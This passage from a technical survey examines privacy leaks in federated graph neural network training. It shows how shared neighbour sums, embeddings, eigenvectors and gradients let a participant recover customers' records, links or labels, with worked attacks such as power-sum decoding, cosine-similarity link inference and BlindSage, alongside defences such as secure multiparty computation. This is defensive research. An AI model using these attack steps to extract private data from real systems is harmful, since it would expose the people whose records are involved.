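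Using cross-client edges makes the model more accurate. On Cora, with ten clients and evenly mixed classes, FedGAT reached 80.2% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for FedGCN and 64.5% for an attention network that ignored those edges.

Ambekar and colleagues argue that the matrices reveal only aggregate information about a neighbourhood. They show that one way of multiplying the matrices gives only the sum of the neighbours' features. If a node has just one neighbour at another client, they would drop that neighbour, as FedGCN does.

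However, a client can also use the matrices to compute sums of squares, and these can separate the neighbours. Suppose bank A gives the loan a weight of 1, the salary 2 and the overdraft 4. Each possible record then has its own number from 0 to 7. Customer c has the number 3 and d has 2. For b's neighbours, bank A subtracts the contribution of a and finds:

- z_c + z_d = 5
- z_c² + z_d² = 13

Only 2 and 3 satisfy both equations, so one neighbour has a loan and draws a salary, and the other only draws a salary. Bank A recovers both records in full, although it cannot tell from the equations which one is c's. It needs one power for each unknown neighbour, and it can compute any power from the matrices. Having several neighbours at other clients therefore gives those neighbours very little protection here, though it gives them some protection in FedGCN.

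In the version that Ambekar and colleagues tested, the server also receives every node's features unencrypted. They suggest adding homomorphic encryption, which would hide the features from the server, but bank A would still receive the same matrices.

### Whether several unknown terms are enough

Yao and colleagues claim that a sum protects its individual terms. This is plausible when the recipient cannot isolate a neighbour by comparing totals and knows little about the possible records. Two later papers disagree about how far this protection goes.

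Aliakbari, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Subgraph Federated Learning via Spectral Methods*, criticise FedGCN with an example in which the features encode the letters of account holders' names as zeros and ones. An attacker with a list of names adds up the codes for different combinations of names in advance, then looks for a sum that matches the total. If a node contributes to several totals, each one narrows the search further.

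With two unknown neighbours and 10,000 possible names, there are about 50 million pairs, which a computer can test quickly. With five unknown neighbours, there are about 800 quadrillion combinations, too many for a simple search to be practical. The attack works best with few neighbours, a limited list of candidates, and features detailed enough to make each combination distinctive. A fraud-detection model would be unlikely to use names as features, but the same search works with other records. In a citation network, an attacker can compile the list of candidates from published papers.

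Aliakbari and colleagues also object that FedGCN's server must have access to the summed features, but this applies only if the clients leave out the encryption. They add that FedGCN's published code does not remove lone neighbours, so its measured accuracy may be higher than it would be with that protection.

*DG-CoLearn* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defends the use of sums, but for a different arrangement, in which the server collects the whole graph and divides it among clients to speed up training. The clients trust the server, and the aim is to stop them from learning about each other's parts of the graph. A client does not know which of its nodes have neighbours elsewhere. For each node with such neighbours, the server returns the sum of those neighbours' features and a second sum for the network's second layer.

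Au and colleagues argue that a client cannot break a sum of its neighbours' records into its parts, because it doesn't know how many records were added or whose they are. Many different sets of neighbours would give the same sum. They also consider two colluding clients whose sums have one neighbour in common. If the sums contain k and m records, the clients have two equations with k + m − 1 unknown records, so there are more unknowns than equations when k + m is greater than 3.

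The bank example does not quite meet this condition. Customer a has one neighbour at bank B and customer b has two, so k + m is exactly 3, and bank A can solve for both records. Au and colleagues acknowledge that the colluders learn a neighbour's features if those features are the only term in both totals.

The condition also covers only two totals at a time. In the example with totals of c and d, c and e, and d and e, any two totals satisfy it because k + m is 4, but all three together determine the three records. A client with many linked nodes has many such totals, even without a partner.

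Au and colleagues also point out that a client receives far fewer numbers than there are possible links in another client's graph. This makes it implausible that a client could reconstruct the whole graph, but an attacker may only want to know whether one particular link exists.

The argument is strongest when clients do not know their cross-client edges, because they then cannot write down the equations. Banks can write them down, since they know who receives their customers' payments. Even in DG-CoLearn's setting, a client could compare a node's sums before and after the graph changes. The method is designed for changing graphs, so clients would regularly have the chance to do this.

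### Sending structure instead of features

FedLap+, by Aliakbari and colleagues, does not use the features of neighbours at other banks. Each bank runs a GNN on its own customers and the links between them. To make up for the missing links between customers of different banks, the prediction also uses r numbers for each customer that describe the customer's position in the whole graph.

These positions come from the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, where A is the adjacency matrix and D has each node's number of neighbours on its diagonal. Some eigenvectors of L give linked nodes similar values. In the four-customer graph, one eigenvector is (1, 0, 0, −1), which places a and d, the only two customers who have not dealt with each other, at opposite ends, with b and c in between. FedLap+ keeps the r eigenvectors whose values differ least between linked nodes.

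No bank has the whole matrix L, so the banks compute the eigenvectors together with a method called Arnoldi iteration:

1. Every customer starts with an arbitrary number.
2. Each bank multiplies a customer's number by the customer's number of neighbours and subtracts the sum of the neighbours' numbers.
3. The banks adjust and rescale the results with coefficients that all of them know, then repeat the calculation with the new numbers.

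The sum in the second step includes customers of other banks. The banks obtain it from encrypted partial sums, as in FedGCN. They exchange no features or labels at this stage. After r repetitions, they train with ordinary updates.

Two earlier designs reveal more during training. In FedStruct, described in *Decoupled Subgraph Federated Learning* (2024), clients share structural vectors for all nodes and receive gradients for them in every round. The basic version of FedLap restricts the exchange to linked nodes and penalises differences between their vectors. But training adapts these vectors to the labels, so Aliakbari and colleagues developed FedLap+ to avoid sharing them.

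The table gives the accuracy that they measured with ten clients. Ordinary federated training exchanges only updates.

| Dataset | Ordinary federated training | FedGCN, two-hop | FedLap+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 65.3% | 82.2% | 79.3% |
| Citeseer | 66.5% | 71.8% | 67.2% |
| PubMed | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.3% |
| Chameleon | 35.9% | 50.2% | 54.3% |

FedLap+ recovers most of the benefit of the cross-client edges on Cora and does better than FedGCN on Chameleon, where linked nodes often belong to different classes. It gains little on Citeseer. The FedGCN results come from the code that keeps lone neighbours.

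### Testing for a link inside another bank

Because the exchange contains no features or labels, the main remaining risk is that one bank discovers links between another bank's customers. Aliakbari and colleagues analyse this risk for two clients, and their analysis also covers the case where all other clients collude against one.

The attacker knows the positions of all the target's nodes and how many neighbours each node has. For any node u, it can use the steps of the iteration to work out the sum of the positions of u's neighbours inside the target's graph. To test whether node v is one of those neighbours, it compares how probable this sum would be with and without a link between u and v. It measures the evidence for a link as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

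If links are independent and equally likely, the evidence approximately follows a normal distribution in both cases, with the same spread but different means. The distance between the two distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about

r / (2np(1 − p))

where n is the number of nodes and p is the probability that two of them share a link. Since np is roughly the average number of neighbours, the test works better when each node has few neighbours, because the sum then has fewer other terms to hide v. A larger r gives the attacker more numbers to compare.

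For PubMed, Aliakbari and colleagues use r = 80, n = 19,717 and p = 0.0005, which gives a divergence of about 4. When a pair is linked, the evidence typically multiplies the odds of a link by about 55 (e⁴).

Aliakbari and colleagues measure privacy by adding the attack's precision, the share of flagged pairs that are linked, to its recall, the share of linked pairs that it flags. An attacker who declares every pair linked has a recall of 1 and a precision close to 0, for a total of about 1. They therefore regard a total below 1 as no meaningful advantage over trivial guessing, and they find that the total for PubMed is below 1 at r = 80.

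But a test can meet this standard and still be good at checking whether a particular suspected pair is linked. If the threshold treats both kinds of error equally, the formula implies that the attacker recognises 92% of linked pairs and wrongly flags 8% of unlinked ones. Only one pair in 2,000 is linked, so false alarms far outnumber real links. The precision is 0.6%, and the total is 0.93. The result is very different if the attacker already has a reason to suspect a particular pair.

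| Chance of a link before the test | Chance after a positive result |
|---|---|
| 0.05%, as for a random pair | 0.6% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 92% |

The value of p also appears too high. Yao and colleagues list 44,338 edges for PubMed, which makes p about 0.00023. Counting every edge in both directions would give about 0.00046, close to the 0.0005 in the analysis. With p at 0.00023, the divergence is about 9 instead of 4. The attacker could then choose a threshold that finds half of all links with about 90% precision, which fails the standard. To bring the divergence back to 4, r would have to be about 36, below the range of 50 to 200 that Aliakbari and colleagues recommend for good accuracy.

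These figures are theoretical, and Aliakbari and colleagues stress that the theory deliberately assumes an "unrealistically strong attacker". A real attacker would usually have to estimate the positions of the target's nodes from the sums it receives, and would not know how many neighbours each node has. When the researchers ran an attack on PubMed's links, it was weaker than the theory predicted.

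This reply is convincing for a large bank with few links to the attacker, but less so when many of the two banks' customers transact with each other. Aliakbari and colleagues write that a client cannot reconstruct the other clients' numbers if those clients have at least as many nodes as it does. The four-customer graph meets this condition, since each bank has two customers, but bank A can still reconstruct the other bank's numbers.

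Suppose a, b, c and d have the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 5 at some step. Bank A receives the sum 2 + 3 = 5 for a, so c's number is 3. For b it receives 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, so d's number is 5. The next number for c, before rescaling, depends on whether c and d are linked:

- If they are, c has three neighbours, and the result is 3 · 3 − (1 + 2 + 5) = 1.
- If they are not, c has two neighbours, and the result is 2 · 3 − (1 + 2) = 3.

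Bank A recovers c's next number from the next set of sums, reverses the rescaling with the shared coefficients, and gets 1. It now knows that c and d have dealt with each other, even though it received no features from bank B.

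## What node embeddings reveal when they are sent in the clear

FedGCN and FedLap+ can encrypt their neighbour sums because the server only has to add them. Other designs send each node's embedding separately, and the recipient reads it.

### Who receives individual embeddings

One such design is the two-party vertical split, in which one company has the graph and the features, and another has the labels. *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the exchange. In each training step, the companies agree on a list of nodes. The graph holder runs its GNN and sends one embedding per node, and the label holder feeds the embeddings into its own layers to predict the labels. The finished model needs the same exchange for every prediction, so the label holder keeps receiving embeddings after training. It can store them and compare nodes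 from different steps.

Banks that each have part of one graph may exchange the embeddings of their boundary nodes. *OptimES* (Naman and Simmhan, 2025) builds on an earlier method in which clients upload these embeddings to a server after each round and download the ones they need before the next. On a Reddit graph divided among four clients, sharing embeddings raised accuracy from 65%, when the clients ignored cross-client edges, to 81%. For a graph of 111 million nodes divided among eight clients, the earlier method transfers 40 million embeddings, or about 31 GB, in every round. OptimES reduces this by leaving out less useful nodes and uploading while training continues.

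The clients never upload raw features. Naman and Simmhan argue that embeddings are safe to share because they give only "an aggregated view" of a node's neighbours, but the aggregate may contain very few customers. In the four-customer graph, bank B does not have the features of bank A's customers, so it computes d's first-layer embedding only from c, d's one neighbour at bank B. With the plain layer and the weights from the first worked example, x_c = (1, 1, 0) gives d the embedding (1, 0).

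Bank A has nearly the same weights, because both banks start each round from the same model. The first column of the weight matrix subtracts overdrafts from loans, so the 1 means that loans outnumber overdrafts by one among d's neighbours at bank B. If bank A knows that d has only one neighbour there, it knows that this customer has a loan and has not been overdrawn.

Encrypting the connection keeps eavesdroppers from reading the embeddings, but the recipient decrypts them on arrival because it needs their values. Additive encryption does not remove this need. A label holder with the encrypted numbers 5 and −7 can compute their encrypted sum but cannot apply ReLU, because it cannot tell which number is negative.

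Hiding the embeddings may not conceal which nodes are related if the recipient still sees the predictions. The survey *Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack that searches for embeddings from which the trained model would produce the observed predictions. The attacker then compares these embeddings to find related nodes.

### Comparing embeddings to find links

The simplest attack on links needs neither the features nor the model's weights. For each pair of nodes, the attacker computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings,

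cos(h_u, h_v) = (h_u · h_v) / (‖h_u‖ ‖h_v‖)

which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. It infers a link if the result is at least a threshold τ.

Wu and colleagues analyse a layer that averages each node's own vector with those of its neighbours. For the four customers, the sums are (2, 2, 2) for a, (2, 3, 2) for both b and c, and (1, 3, 1) for d. Dividing each sum by its number of terms gives the average and does not change the cosine between any two vectors.

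| Pair | Cosine similarity | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| b and c | 1.00 | Yes |
| a and b, a and c | 0.98 | Yes |
| b and d, c and d | 0.95 | Yes |
| a and d | 0.87 | No |

A threshold of 0.9 recovers all five links. The attack would fail if the layer left out each node's own vector, because a and d, the only unlinked pair, would both have the sum (1, 2, 1) and look the most similar.

The attack can work even when linked nodes have unrelated features and no shared neighbours. Suppose every customer has nine neighbours, so each embedding is an average of ten feature vectors. For two such linked nodes, u and v, both averages include x_u and x_v. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so only these two shared vectors contribute much to the similarity, which is about 2/10 = 0.2.

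The similarity between two customers whose averages share no vectors is close to 0, with a typical deviation of 1/√d for d features. That deviation is 0.25 with 16 features, which would hide the signal, but only 0.03 with 1,000. Adding features can therefore make links easier to find, even if the features are unrelated to them.

### A guarantee for sparse graphs

Wu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. For a graph with n nodes and a GNN with L layers, there is a threshold of the order of 1/(C log n)^(2L) at which, with probability at least 1 − 2/n²,

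- the attack misses no links, and
- it wrongly flags at most a share (C log n)^(2L) / n of the unlinked pairs.

C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the graph. The theorem has four conditions:

- Links form independently of each other, and the expected number of neighbours of each node is below a constant times log n.
- The features are independent random numbers from a normal distribution.
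- The number of features is much larger than (C log n)^(6L+2) · log n.
- The GNN is linear, and its weight matrix does not stretch some directions far more than others. If κ is the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, κ² must be at most √(d / log n) / (8 (C log n)^(3L)).

The guarantee weakens as layers are added. With L layers, the embeddings of two nodes up to 2L steps apart can share terms, and the proof counts all such unlinked pairs as possible false alarms. With C = 1, for example, the limit on false alarms for a graph of 10,000 nodes is 0.85% with one layer and 72% with two. Deep GNNs also tend to make all embeddings alike, so the attacker has smaller differences to work with.

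Even if the attacker wrongly flags only a small share of unlinked pairs, these false alarms can outnumber the real links. If each of 10,000 nodes has about nine neighbours, the graph has some 46,000 links and 50 million unlinked pairs. The limit of 0.85% would allow up to about 420,000 false alarms, or nine for every real link. The theorem therefore guarantees that the attacker finds every link, but most of the pairs it flags could still be unlinked.

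The third condition is also far from realistic. With C = 1, one layer and 10,000 nodes, a customer would need many more than 480 million features. Wu and colleagues attribute this requirement to their method of proof. In their simulations on sparse random graphs of up to 1,000 nodes, the attack was nearly perfect with many features (they tried up to 2,048) and few layers.

### Why dense groups are harder to attack

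A second theorem covers graphs of K equal-sized groups, in which two nodes are linked with probability p if they belong to the same group and q otherwise. If p stays fixed as the graph grows, each node is linked to a large part of its own group, so the averages become almost the same for every node in the group, whether or not two particular members are linked.

Wu and colleagues prove that, with enough features and no learned weights, at least one of the following holds for any fixed threshold:

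- The attack wrongly flags at least (1 − p)/2K of the unlinked pairs and misses at least q/2 of the links.
- It wrongly flags at least (1 − p)/2K + (1 − q)/2 of the unlinked pairs.
- It misses at least p/2K + q/2 of the links.

None of these errors shrinks as the graph grows, but they can be small. For the values used in the simulations (K = 3, p = 0.3 and q = 0.05), the third case guarantees only that the attacker misses at least 7.5% of the links.

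In such a graph, an attacker who can identify the groups could guess that every pair of nodes within a group is linked. The attacker would find about three quarters of the links, but 70% of the guessed pairs would be unlinked. Individual payments are therefore better protected than group membership, which can also be sensitive.

### Results on real graphs

Wu and colleagues also tested the attack on eight real graphs, using embeddings of 128 numbers. The table gives the AUC for a two-layer GCN before and after training. As a baseline, the first column shows how well an attacker could do by comparing the raw features.

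| Dataset | Raw features | Untrained GCN | Trained GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 0.462 | 0.873 | 0.794 |
| Chameleon | 0.552 | 0.879 | 0.823 |
| Actor | 0.447 | 0.871 | 0.785 |
| Cora | 0.803 | 0.998 | 0.978 |
| Citeseer | 0.874 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| PubMed | 0.876 | 0.997 | 0.892 |
| Amazon Products | 0.520 | 0.996 | 0.945 |
| Reddit | 0.959 | 0.973 | 0.951 |

The results on Amazon Products are the clearest evidence that embeddings themselves leak links. Predicting links from the raw features is hardly better than guessing there, but the trained embeddings separate linked from unlinked pairs very well. On Reddit, an attacker with the raw features would do just as well without the embeddings.

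Training made the attack less accurate on every dataset, possibly because trained weight matrices are more uneven. Depth mattered less than the theorem might suggest. With five layers instead of two, the AUC for trained GCNs changed by at most two percentage points on six datasets and rose by three to four on PubMed and Amazon Products.

Even so, wrongly flagging just 1% of Cora's unlinked pairs as linked would produce nearly 37,000 false alarms, about seven for every real link.

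### Rebuilding a graph from its eigenvectors

The vectors that describe a node's position in the graph can also reveal links. In FedLap+, the banks compute these positions together without sending each other the eigenvectors. *Spectral Embeddings Leak Graph Topology* (Nguyen-Cong, Hy and Dinh, 2026) studies what happens when clients do share them.

In the main setting, a client forms a patch from a node and all its direct neighbours. It computes the eigenvectors of the patch's Laplacian, keeps those with the smallest eigenvalues, up to 32, then adds noise and shares the result. The attacker passively collects patches for 60% of the nodes. The attack, AFR, has three stages.

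1. **Finding links within each patch.** AFR combines the eigenvectors u_r and their eigenvalues λ_r into the matrix H = Σ e^(−tλ_r) u_r u_rᵀ, where t is a fixed number. With all the eigenvectors and a small t, H is approximately I − tL, where L is the Laplacian. Entries for linked pairs are then larger than entries for unlinked pairs, so a threshold can separate them.
2. **Joining the patches.** An eigenvector is equally valid with its signs reversed, so the coordinates of two patches may not match. AFR rotates one patch until the nodes it has in common with the other line up, and ignores nodes that fit badly. It starts with the patches that seem most reliable.
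3. **Correcting the whole.** AFR adjusts all the rotations together to reduce accumulated errors. It then infers links between pieces that it could not join from how often two nodes appear in the same patches.

AFR recovered links with an F1 score of 74.3% on Cora, 66.4% on the much larger OGBN-ArXiv, and between 51% and 75% across all nine datasets. It outperformed five other methods on seven of the datasets, though on Cora the runner-up reached 73.1%. Doubling the noise lowered AFR's score on Cora to 69.1%. When the noise was strong enough to reduce node classification accuracy from 81.4% to 73.3%, AFR still scored 55.7%.

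These scores are weaker evidence of what eigenvectors reveal than they seem, because the attacker also knows which nodes belong to each patch. If it knows which node's neighbourhood a patch covers, it can get that node's links directly from the list of members. With patches for a random 60% of nodes, this would find about 84% of all links with no false positives, for an F1 score of 91%.

Many patches are also so small that limiting the number of eigenvectors hides nothing. On Cora, a node and its direct neighbours total five nodes on average, and a patch of that size has only five eigenvectors. Without noise, these and their eigenvalues fully determine the links. This probably explains why keeping 64 eigenvectors instead of 16 raised the score only from 72.3% to 74.6%.

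Nguyen-Cong and colleagues prove that the first stage recovers every link in a patch if the entries of the full matrix for linked and unlinked pairs differ by more than 2e^(−tλ), where λ is the first omitted eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of their normalised Laplacian cannot exceed 2, so with t = 0.8, as in their experiments, the required difference is at least 0.404. No entry for a pair of nodes can exceed 0.399, so at this setting the proof cannot apply to any patch with omitted eigenvectors.

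They also propose that an attacker can efficiently recover a whole graph once a client shares enough of the graph's eigenvectors, though they give only a heuristic argument and state that a full proof is still missing. Even without that proof, a client that shares named neighbourhoods with their eigenvectors has come close to sharing the links.

### Labels in the returned gradients

In a vertical split, the label holder also returns a gradient for each embedding. Zari and colleagues used these gradients to look for links, but the gradients reveal the labels more directly. With a single linear layer and two classes, each gradient is (prediction − label) · A, where A is the layer's weight vector.

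Suppose the layer's weights A are (1, 2). A customer with no fraud (label 0) and a prediction of 0.3 gets the gradient (0.3, 0.6). A customer with fraud (label 1) and a prediction of 0.4 gets (−0.6, −1.2). The gradients point in opposite directions, so the data holder can sort its customers into two groups without knowing A.

BlindSage, an attack from *Label Inference Attacks against Node-level Vertical Federated GNNs*, extends this idea to more classes and unknown layers. The attacker is an honest-but-curious client with its own features, edges and GNN.

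1. It builds a copy of the server's layers with random weights and gives each node an equal probability of belonging to every class.
2. It runs its embeddings through the copy and computes the gradients that its own GNN would receive if the guessed labels were right.
3. It measures how far these are from the real gradients, and adjusts both the copy's weights and the guessed labels to bring them closer.
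4. After every adjustment, it assigns each node to its most probable class. It makes ten adjustments per training epoch.

The attacker can save the gradients and run the attack after training, so the other parties see no sign of it. If the attacker does not know how many classes there are, it estimates the number by clustering its embeddings. The table shows the share of labels that BlindSage recovered when the clients used GCNs.

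| Dataset | Attacker knows the number of classes and the server's layers | Knows only the number of classes | Knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Citeseer | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| PubMed | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Polblogs | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Reddit | 32% | 30% | 28% |
| Arxiv | 37% | 36% | 35% |

The attack is far less accurate on the two large graphs, although its 37% accuracy on Arxiv is still well above the 2.5% expected from guessing among 40 classes. These results use the learning rate that worked best in each case. A real attacker has no labels to help it choose the learning rate, so it may do worse.

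The gradients also don't reveal which class is which. In the example, swapping "fraud" and "no fraud" for every customer and changing A to (−1, −2) would produce exactly the same gradients. To tell the classes apart, the attacker needs some outside clue, such as the fact that fraud is rare or the label of one customer. Most label attacks assume more than this, such as the exact set of classes, the server's layers or a labelled dataset, according to *Toward More Practical Label Inference Attacks Against Graph-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Jiang and Zhu, 2026).

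### Attempts to protect the labels

BlindSage tests six existing defences: limiting the size of the gradients, adding noise to them, sending only the largest entries, altering a random selection of entries, rounding them to a few values, and blurring the labels. Most settings that stopped the attack also severely reduced the model's accuracy. Withholding 90% of the gradient entries left the model accurate, but the attacker still recovered over 70% of the labels. The one clear success was on Citeseer, where a very strict limit on gradient size reduced the attack's accuracy to about 40% and left the model's at about 60%.

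They then designed a defence that computes the clients' gradients from blurred labels but trains the server's layers for an extra step on the real labels. The attack's accuracy fell from 100% to between 72% and 76% on the four smaller datasets, which is a useful reduction but still exposes most of the labels. The model lost no accuracy on Cora and PubMed, 4 percentage points on Citeseer and 9 on Polblogs.

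Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) later questioned how much the data holders' part of the network learns about labels. In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, they studied attacks that infer labels from a client's own embeddings, using images rather than graphs. They argue that these attacks succeed mainly because images with the same label look alike. To test this, they replaced the labels with broader ones, such as whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The reported accuracy of one attack fell from 94% to 19%.

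Most of that fall comes from how the results are rescaled. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, Liu and colleagues rescale the results so that random guessing always scores 10% on this dataset. With two classes, guessing is right half the time, so a perfect attack would score only 20%. The reported 19% means the attacker still got about 93% of the labels right. On photographs of house numbers, however, the accuracy of an attack that clusters the embeddings did fall to the level of guessing.

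They also found that an attack that groups gradients did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. Attacks that use the sign of a gradient taken directly from the final scores worked as well as before. They did not test BlindSage, which trains a copy of the server's layers, so their results do not explain its success on small graphs.

The proposed defence gives the label holder more of the network's layers and the data holders fewer. On the house-number data, moving three layers to the label holder cut the clustering attack's accuracy from 73% to 21%, and an attack that used some labelled examples fell from 84% to 65%. The model's own accuracy changed by less than 3 percentage points.

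For a GNN, this may protect the labels but expose more of the graph. The company with the edges has to run the message-passing layers itself, because giving them away would reveal the edges. If it gives away the layers after them, it has to send embeddings that have been through fewer layers, which may make features or links easier to recover.

### When a sum can replace individual embeddings

Encrypted addition can hide an embedding if the recipient's next step is itself an addition. In the vertical design of Chen and colleagues, the server can average the embeddings that several holders compute for the same customer. They could add these under encryption, so the server would see only the average. Joining embeddings end to end, as BlindSage's tests did, is not necessarily an obstacle. If the next layer is linear, its output is

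W [h₁; h₂] = W₁h₁ + W₂h₂

where W₁ and W₂ are the parts of the weight matrix that apply to each holder's embedding. Each holder could compute its own term, and the server would need only the total. The result would still be one vector per customer, however, and the server could compare these vectors to look for links.

For boundary nodes, banks could exchange encrypted sums of neighbours' embeddings at each layer instead of individual vectors, because a plain GNN layer, unlike an attention layer, needs only the sum. They would have to do this in every round, since the embeddings change with the weights. Each bank could still compare the decrypted sums to isolate single neighbours.

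Clients can sometimes make secure aggregation possible by changing what they share. A knowledge graph stores facts such as "a owns company e" and has a vector for each thing and each type of relation. *Efficient Federated Learning on Knowledge Graphs via Privacy-preserving Relation Embedding Aggregation* (2022) has clients share only the relation vectors. Several clients have a vector for "owns", so secure aggregation can add them together. If only one bank knows a customer, no other client has a vector for that customer to add. In tests of this method, the researchers gave the server the vectors for things without their names, and it could still reconstruct far less of the graph than when clients shared those vectors themselves.

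Summing embeddings cannot hide them when one company has the entire graph and another has the labels. Each customer has only one embedding, which the label holder must turn into a prediction for that customer. Adding several customers' embeddings together would destroy the information the label holder needs. To keep the embeddings private, the two companies must either run the label holder's layers under encryption as well or add enough noise that the embeddings reveal less.

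## Training entirely under encryption and hiding the shape of the graph

A label holder that reads embeddings can search them for links, and a bank that decrypts neighbour sums can recover a single customer's data by subtraction. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) hides these intermediate results. The parties run all of training, including ReLU and the gradients, on numbers that none of them can read, and reconstruct only the result they agreed on in advance.

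### Adding and multiplying hidden numbers

Most MPC systems for GNNs use secret sharing, which splits each number into random parts called shares. Suppose one company has the number 3 and another has 5, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The first company picks 41 at random, keeps it, and sends 62 to the second, because 41 + 62 = 103, which wraps around to 3. The second splits its 5 the same way, keeping 25 and sending 80. Like a masked update, a single share is random and reveals nothing about the original number.

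To add the two numbers, each company adds its shares. All sums keep only their last two digits. The first company gets 41 + 80 = 121, which becomes 21, and the second gets 62 + 25 = 87. These add up to 108, which becomes 8. The companies can also multiply a shared number by a public one without exchanging anything.

To multiply two shared numbers, the companies need shares of two random numbers, u and v, and of their product. These three numbers are called a Beaver triple. Before training, the companies can get their shares from a helper who never sees their data, or produce them together with slower cryptography. In this example, u is 7 and v is 4.

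| Value | First company's share | Second company's share |
|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | 41 | 62 |
| y = 5 | 80 | 25 |
| u = 7 | 50 | 57 |
| v = 4 | 90 | 14 |
| uv = 28 | 33 | 95 |

The companies reveal x − u = −4 and y − v = 1 to each other. Neither knows u or v, so the differences reveal nothing about x or y. The product is then

xy = uv + (x − u)v + (y − v)u + (x − u)(y − v) = 28 − 16 + 7 − 4 = 15

Each term on the right is either public or a shared number multiplied by a public one, so each company can compute its share of the result on its own. Only one of them adds the last term. Their shares are 19 and 96, which add up to 115, or 15 modulo 100. The same method works for whole matrices, with a random matrix to hide each one.

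### ReLU, softmax and gradients

Computing ReLU requires knowing whether a number is negative, which no single share reveals. In *SecGNN* (Wang, Zheng and Jia, 2022), the servers write their shares in binary and run an addition circuit on the hidden bits. The leading bit of the sum gives the sign, still in shared form, and multiplying by it keeps a positive number or turns a negative one into zero. Finding the sign of a 64-bit number takes six rounds of messages, totalling 732 bits. A hidden layer with 16 numbers for each of Cora's 2,708 papers would need about 4 MB of messages for this step, so ReLU is not the main obstacle.

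Softmax, the function that turns final scores into probabilities, uses exponentials and division, which can both be approximated with multiplications. Wang and colleagues approximate eˣ as (1 + x/256)²⁵⁶, which takes eight squarings and gives 2.713 instead of 2.718 for x = 1. To find 1/x, they start with a guess y and repeatedly replace it with y(2 − xy). For x = 4, a guess of 0.2 becomes 0.24 and then 0.2496.

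Computing gradients uses the same operations, so the servers can also update the weights without reading them. Despite its approximations, *SecGNN* classified 78% of Cora's test papers correctly, the same share as ordinary training. The servers do learn whether the error has almost stopped falling, because they use this to decide when to end training.

### Links that show without being read

An ordinary GNN program keeps a list of each node's neighbours and fetches only their vectors. If the servers did this with shares, they would fetch the rows for b and c to compute customer a's sum. They could not read the rows, but the fetches would reveal to them that a is linked to b and c. The number of fetches alone would show that a has two neighbours and b has three. The number and size of messages between two servers can reveal the same facts to someone watching the network.

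*CryptGNN* (Sen, Ma and Borcea, 2025) assumes that servers monitor the order of steps and which data each step accesses. To be safe against this, a program must be oblivious, meaning that its visible steps do not depend on the hidden data.

Multiplying by the full adjacency matrix is oblivious because the servers treat every pair of nodes alike, but most of the work is wasted. Cora's matrix has 2,708 × 2,708 = 7,333,264 entries. Its 5,429 citations, counted in both directions, fill only 10,858 of them, or about one in 675. Stored as 64-bit numbers, one copy of the matrix takes up 59 MB. Multiplying it by Cora's 1,433 features entry by entry would take 10.5 billion multiplications, of which 15.6 million would involve a real link.

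Matrix versions of the Beaver triple reduce the traffic because the servers mask each matrix once instead of for every multiplication, but they still have to mask every entry. *VIRGOS* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in tests this method needed 25.1 MB for 1,000 nodes, 100.3 MB for 2,000 and 626 MB for 5,000, or about 25 bytes per entry. At that rate, Cora would need about 184 MB for each pass through the matrix. That is manageable, but the matrix for a bank with a million customers would have a trillion entries, and one copy would take up 8 terabytes.

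### Padding the lists of neighbours

*SecGNN* stores each node's neighbours in a list and pads every list to the length of the longest. The most connected paper in Cora has 169 links, so every paper's list has 169 entries. The owner fills the spare entries with other nodes and gives those links a weight of zero, so they do not affect the sums.

| How the servers store Cora's links | Entries | Entries per real one |
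|---|---|---|
| Real links, in both directions | 10,858 | 1 |
| Lists padded to 169 places | 457,652 | 42 |
| Full matrix | 7,333,264 | 675 |

The padding hides how many neighbours each node has, but the servers must also fetch the neighbours' vectors without learning whose they are. Wang and colleagues use three servers, which rotate the list of vectors by a new secret amount before each lookup. If customer c is third in a list of four and the rotation is two places, a server opens position 1. That server holds only part of the rotation, so position 1 could belong to any customer. If the servers reused a rotation, two lookups of the same customer would open the same position, and the pattern of repeats would expose the graph.

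Each lookup therefore transfers the whole list twice. Wang and colleagues report that looking up one feature vector in Cora transfers 0.06 GB. This is hard to reconcile with their total of 3.6 GB for 30 epochs of training, plus 5.3 GB of preparation, since 3.6 GB would cover only 60 such lookups. Zheng and colleagues measured 18.99 GB per epoch when they ran *SecGNN* on Cora, about 64 times the per-epoch amount implied by the original figures.

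### How Virgos moves vectors along hidden edges

Virgos, by Zheng and colleagues, is designed for two companies, one that holds the graph and one that holds the features. For example, a social network might hold the friendships and a bank the account records. The company with the graph knows its structure, so it can plan the route of every vector in advance. The two companies then only have to carry out the plan without revealing it.

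Suppose the bank has one number for each of the four customers: 3 for a, 5 for b, 2 for c and 6 for d. Customer a has two neighbours, b and c have three each, and d has two, so the companies need ten copies of these numbers in all.

1. They subtract each customer's number from the next one's, which gives 3, 2, −3, 4.
2. They move each difference to the place where that customer's copies should begin, with zeros in between: 3, 0, 2, 0, 0, −3, 0, 0, 4, 0.
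3. They compute running totals, which turn the list into 3, 3, 5, 5, 5, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6.
4. They rearrange the copies by recipient. Customer a gets 5 and 2, b gets 3, 2 and 6, c gets 3, 5 and 6, and d gets 5 and 2.
5. They compute running totals again, this time from the end of the list, and pick out the total at the start of each customer's group: 39, 32, 21, 7.
6. They subtract from each total the one after it, which leaves 7, 11, 14, 7.

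These are the neighbour sums. For b, for example, 3 + 2 + 6 = 11.

The steps that take differences and running totals are the same for every graph of this size, and each company can carry them out on its own shares. Only the rearrangements depend on who is linked to whom. Zheng and colleagues prove that any sparse matrix can be broken down this way into five rearrangements, two steps that keep some entries and set the rest to zero, one multiplication by the edge weights, and public sums and differences.

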